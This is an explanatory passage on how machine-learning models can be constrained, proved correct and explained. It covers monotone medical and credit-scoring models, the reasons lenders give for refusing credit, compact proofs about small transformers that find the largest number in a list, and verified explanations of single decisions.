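In a separate comparison over 50 trials, the lists were 90.7 percent accurate with the rules and 90.6 percent without them. The higher ratings therefore reflect greater willingness to use the lists, with no measurable gain in reliability. That willingness can still benefit patients if doctors start following an accurate list they would otherwise have ignored.

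The researchers also reversed every rule, so that, for example, greater age counted as evidence against dementia. Accuracy fell only to 88.1 percent. Because a model can score nearly as well with every rule reversed, high accuracy is weak evidence that its designer chose the right rules.

The same researchers repeated the comparison in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), adding data on the risk of intellectual disability. Experts were again more willing, on average, to use lists that followed the expected directions, and those lists were at least as accurate as the others.

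These results concern lists of four or five tests that a doctor can read in full. They don't show that doctors would accept a large neural network because someone had proved it monotone. They also suggest a danger, since doctors who prefer effects in the expected direction would favour the model that moved the asthma effect to the inhaler over the one that showed it openly.

### Reasons for refusing credit

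US lenders have a further motive for using monotone models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require a lender who rejects an application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low does not meet this requirement.

A practitioner in the *Monotone models* discussion explains that monotonicity helps lenders give applicants sensible reasons for a decision. "Your total debt is too high" makes sense if more debt never helps the applicant. If the model's curve for debt were U-shaped, low debt could also count against applicants, and the lender might have to tell someone that their debt was too low. A monotone model almost always avoids such explanations.

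Monotonicity doesn't determine which reason matters most, though. Suppose a model calculates risk as debt times the number of missed payments, so that neither input can lower it. The lender rejects an applicant with a debt of 3 and two missed payments, whose risk is 6, and compares them with a typical successful applicant, who has a debt of 1, one missed payment and a risk of 1. The lender has to divide the difference of 5 between the two inputs:

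| Order of changes | Due to debt | Due to missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first (6 → 2 → 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Missed payments first (6 → 3 → 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Average of both orders | 3 | 2 |

The main reason is debt in one order and missed payments in the other. SHAP, the scoring method from the first section, averages the two orders, which makes debt the main reason. But averaging is a convention, and comparing the applicant with a different borrower could change the result. Provenir, which sells credit-decision software, warns that monotonicity alone is not enough to turn SHAP scores into the reasons lenders report, because inputs can interact.

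Correlated inputs can also distort the reasons a lender gives. If training has moved the effect of a restricted input to an unrestricted one, the lender may name the unrestricted input in its letter. That reason would match the model's calculation but mislead the applicant about what had counted against them, much as the driving model's output indicated a red light when it stopped for a pedestrian.

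The guarantee does support telling a rejected applicant that reducing their debt will not raise their predicted risk if every other input stays the same. But if the model also counts savings, an applicant who uses them to pay off a loan changes two inputs at once, and their predicted risk may rise.

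## Proofs about small transformers, with and without an explanation

A bank can prove, without knowing how a network calculates risk, that the network never rewards extra debt. But knowing how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. Researchers have tested this on tasks small enough for a computer to try every possible input, which lets them compare the proof with the true result.

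Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They started each network from a different random point and showed it less than 2.5 percent of the possible lists. They then tried to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy over all lists. Such a guarantee allows some errors, unlike a hard constraint.

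### Running every input

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists and count the correct answers. This proof by exhaustion requires no understanding of the network and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent.

The computation required grows very quickly, however. Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of possible lists by 64. Doubling the range of numbers multiplies it by 16 for lists of four and by 1,024 for lists of ten. For lists of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that the proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020.

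### How the networks find the largest number

The researchers examined the networks' weights to work out what they compute, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Each network has a single attention step, which gives every number in the list an attention weight and mixes the numbers' contributions in proportion to these weights, which add up to 1.

The networks had learned to give larger numbers more weight and to copy the number with the most weight. On average, a number gets about 3.44 times the weight of the integer one smaller. In the list 10, 20, 50, 49, the 50 therefore gets about 77 percent of the weight and the 49 about 23 percent. The order of the list hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention step that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.93 percent.

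### A shorter proof, step by step

The first shortcut replaces full lists with simpler cases. In the list 10, 20, 50, 30, the program keeps the largest number, 50, and the last number, 30, which has a special role in the attention step. It then checks the network with two 10s in the remaining places, and again with two 20s. Because the network mixes the numbers' contributions, the result with one 10 and one 20 can be no worse than the worse of these two cases. The full argument is more complicated because the attention weights change with the numbers, but Gross and colleagues prove that it holds for this type of network.

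Next, the program assumes the least favourable order for each case, so one check covers every order. This reduces accuracy only slightly because position has little effect. Finally, the program counts a list as correct only if all its cases pass.

Every case now contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are only 87,360 such combinations, each with a few possibilities for how often the numbers appear. A longer list adds more of those possibilities but no new combinations. The researchers call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

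An even shorter proof uses the attention pattern to avoid checking the third number separately. In the network the researchers examined most closely, full attention to the largest number typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of any other. Full attention to a different number can favour a wrong answer by about 43 points. A number just below the largest gets about a third as much weight as the largest, so its harmful effect is about 13 points, which could outweigh the 7-point lead. For a number four below the largest, the effect is about 0.3 points.

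If all the other numbers are far enough below the largest, the program can check them all at once by assuming the worst one. That leaves 2,080 pairs of largest and last numbers to check. The program counts lists with a close runner-up as failures, even if the network answers them correctly. That alone excludes about 6.9 percent of lists for this network.

### Length, tightness and understanding

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: exhaustion, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter proof. They also trained 604 networks for longer lists or a wider range of numbers. The table gives the approximate number of operations for each proof and the average accuracy it guarantees:

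| Task | Exhaustion | Cubic proof | Shorter proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers, 0 to 63 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵, 95.3% | 2²¹, 70.2% |
| 5 numbers, 0 to 63 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶, 94.1% | 2²², 70.5% |
| 10 numbers, 0 to 63 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸, 91.4% | 2²³, 67.4% |
| 10 numbers, 0 to 127 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹, 88.2% | 2²⁴, 62.2% |
| 20 numbers, 0 to 63 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹, 88.4% | 2²⁴, 56.1% |

Average true accuracy was at least 99.5 percent in every row, though the researchers could only estimate it from samples for the longer lists. For lists of four numbers, the cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proof needs 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but it guarantees an accuracy another 25 points lower.

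Shorter proofs used more understanding, meaning that they relied more on the explanation and looked up fewer values in the network. They also gave looser guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, however, the guarantee was usually tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so understanding doesn't necessarily make a proof worse. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed almost nothing without extra techniques based on the explanation.

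### Small errors that add up

The networks fit the explanation only approximately. Their attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, or tables of numbers, and the dominant pattern in the result is that larger input numbers get higher scores. After the researchers removed this pattern and a few smaller ones, the remainder looked like random noise.

In the network they examined most closely, this noise changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. That is harmless, because each step from one number to the next adds about 7 on the same scale. But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices, which is the expensive calculation that a short proof tries to avoid. Cheaper methods give much higher limits:

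| Method | Limit on the effect of the noise |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and read off the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply the matrices, then apply a general formula | 10.7 |
| Apply the formula to each matrix and multiply the results | 43 |
| Do the same with a cheaper formula | 2,732 |

The last limit is useless for a proof because it equals almost 400 steps between neighbouring numbers, and the whole range has only 63. The errors largely cancel, but without a short explanation of why, a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The researchers lowered the limit to 5.67 with a technique that avoids multiplying all four matrices. They suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists, and suggest estimating the typical effect of noise instead of assuming the worst.

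*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for making such estimates, which calculates a network's average output from its weights without running any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed random sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer outcomes, which could make it useful for estimating the risk of a rare but serious failure. However, the networks had random weights, not trained ones, and the method produces estimates rather than guarantees.

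### When a proof exposes a gap in an explanation

A good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple any mechanistic explanation is.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to a type of network for which two earlier papers had given competing explanations. The networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so a computer can easily check all 14,400 pairs.

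According to one of these explanations, each neuron responds identically to whole groups of rearrangements. A proof based on it could guarantee no more than 0 percent accuracy for any of the 100 networks, although their true accuracy was 100 percent. A proof based on the researchers' own explanation, which also describes how the neurons work together, guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks. This proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for exhaustion.

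The new explanation also guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. When the researchers inspected these networks, they found that many did work differently from the explanation. A more common test, in which researchers change parts of a network and observe the effect, had been less informative because it gave similar results even for a network that the older explanation could not describe. Still, a guarantee of 0 percent doesn't refute an explanation, which may be partly right or may have lost too much when someone turned it into a proof.

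*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to a part of the network that is harder to explain, the ReLU layer. The networks it studies add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers knew what the ReLU layer achieved but had confirmed it only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of a narrow rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate the total area. This let them put an upper limit on the layer's error without running every pair of numbers.

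In all these cases, people had to write the proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity in many layers of a network into simpler features. On a 33-million-weight language model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds for a single layer but none for the whole model. Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron at once.

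Other researchers prove statements about the explanation itself. Their explanation is a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image classifiers and prove that each circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous range of inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit stays the same after a limited number of changes to the data used to find it. The paper warns that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model.

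### Proved explanations of single decisions

Verifiers can also help explain individual decisions. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of inputs that fixes the decision whatever values the other inputs take within a stated range. The explanation is minimal if removing any input from the set would break this guarantee.

Suppose a model refuses a loan if the applicant has been bankrupt, or has both high debt and low income. One applicant has all three problems. To find a minimal explanation, a program starts with all three inputs fixed and tries to release them one by one:

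| Input released | Inputs still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | High debt, low income | No | Leave it out |
| Debt | Low income | Yes, without bankruptcy and with low debt | Keep it |
| Income | High debt | Yes, without bankruptcy and with high income | Keep it |

The explanation is "high debt and low income". If the program releases income first, then debt, it can leave out both, and the explanation becomes "bankruptcy". Both explanations are minimal, but only the second is the smallest possible. Both are true, so the proof doesn't determine which reason the lender should give.

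The program can't test each input separately and then release all those that seem irrelevant. Here, releasing any one of the three leaves the refusal unchanged, but releasing all three does not.

For a neural network, a verifier answers the question in the third column. In an example from Bassan and colleagues, a network given the inputs 0, 1 and 1 scores one class 15 and another 46. When they fix the last two inputs and let the first vary from 0 to 1, interval bounds put the scores in [15, 22] and [46, 55]. The second class always scores higher, so the last two inputs are a sufficient explanation.

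An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the basic method runs the verifier once for each. To save time, Bassan and colleagues merge similar neurons into a smaller network, built so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. They then enlarge the network step by step to remove unnecessary pixels from the explanation. In their tests, faster methods without proofs usually chose insufficient sets of pixels.

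In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on the combined effect of many pixels, so their program can safely release a whole group at once. They produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Exact methods cannot handle networks of that size. The drawback is that the explanations may include more pixels than necessary, although the researchers can limit how far they are from minimal.

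These explanations identify pixels but don't show what the pixels represent in the network or how the network uses them. Each explanation covers one image and usually only small changes to it, and the class the network predicts may be wrong. If a robustness certificate already proves that no permitted change alters the class, the smallest sufficient explanation is the empty set, so the method has no pixels to report.

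### Whether trust needs an explanation

A sound proof is enough for someone who cares only about a stated property. Explaining what each neuron does would not make Bak and Tran's collision avoidance proof for fast drones any more certain.

A convincing explanation, by contrast, may support no guarantee, as with the disputed account of the rearrangement networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that such explanations are often incomplete and harder to obtain for large models, and that a fix for one model's behaviour may not work on another. It concludes that there is "a clear gap between mechanistic explanation and reliable control or safety guarantees".

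The argument for understanding starts from the fact that people can prove only the properties they think of. The pneumonia researchers could have written a rule about asthma, but they found the similar errors for other conditions only by using a readable model.

The transformers that find the largest number in a list are a smaller example. They copy numbers below about 7 unreliably. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million possible lists consist entirely of such numbers, so a test on 1,000 random lists would probably include none of them, but someone who understands the mechanism would know to check them.

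A search can find unforeseen failures even when nobody understands how the model works. Bak and Tran's search treated the networks as black boxes, yet it found collisions that nobody had predicted. This was possible because "collision" has a precise definition that covers every way of colliding. No comparable definition covers every way a medical model can misread its data, so understanding matters more there. But understanding helps only if it covers the part of the model where the fault lies, and explanations of large models still leave most of the computation unexplained.

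Understanding a network can also suggest what to prove about it. After finding the weakness with small numbers, an engineer could try to prove that the network is correct whenever the largest number is at least 7, and use another method for the other lists.
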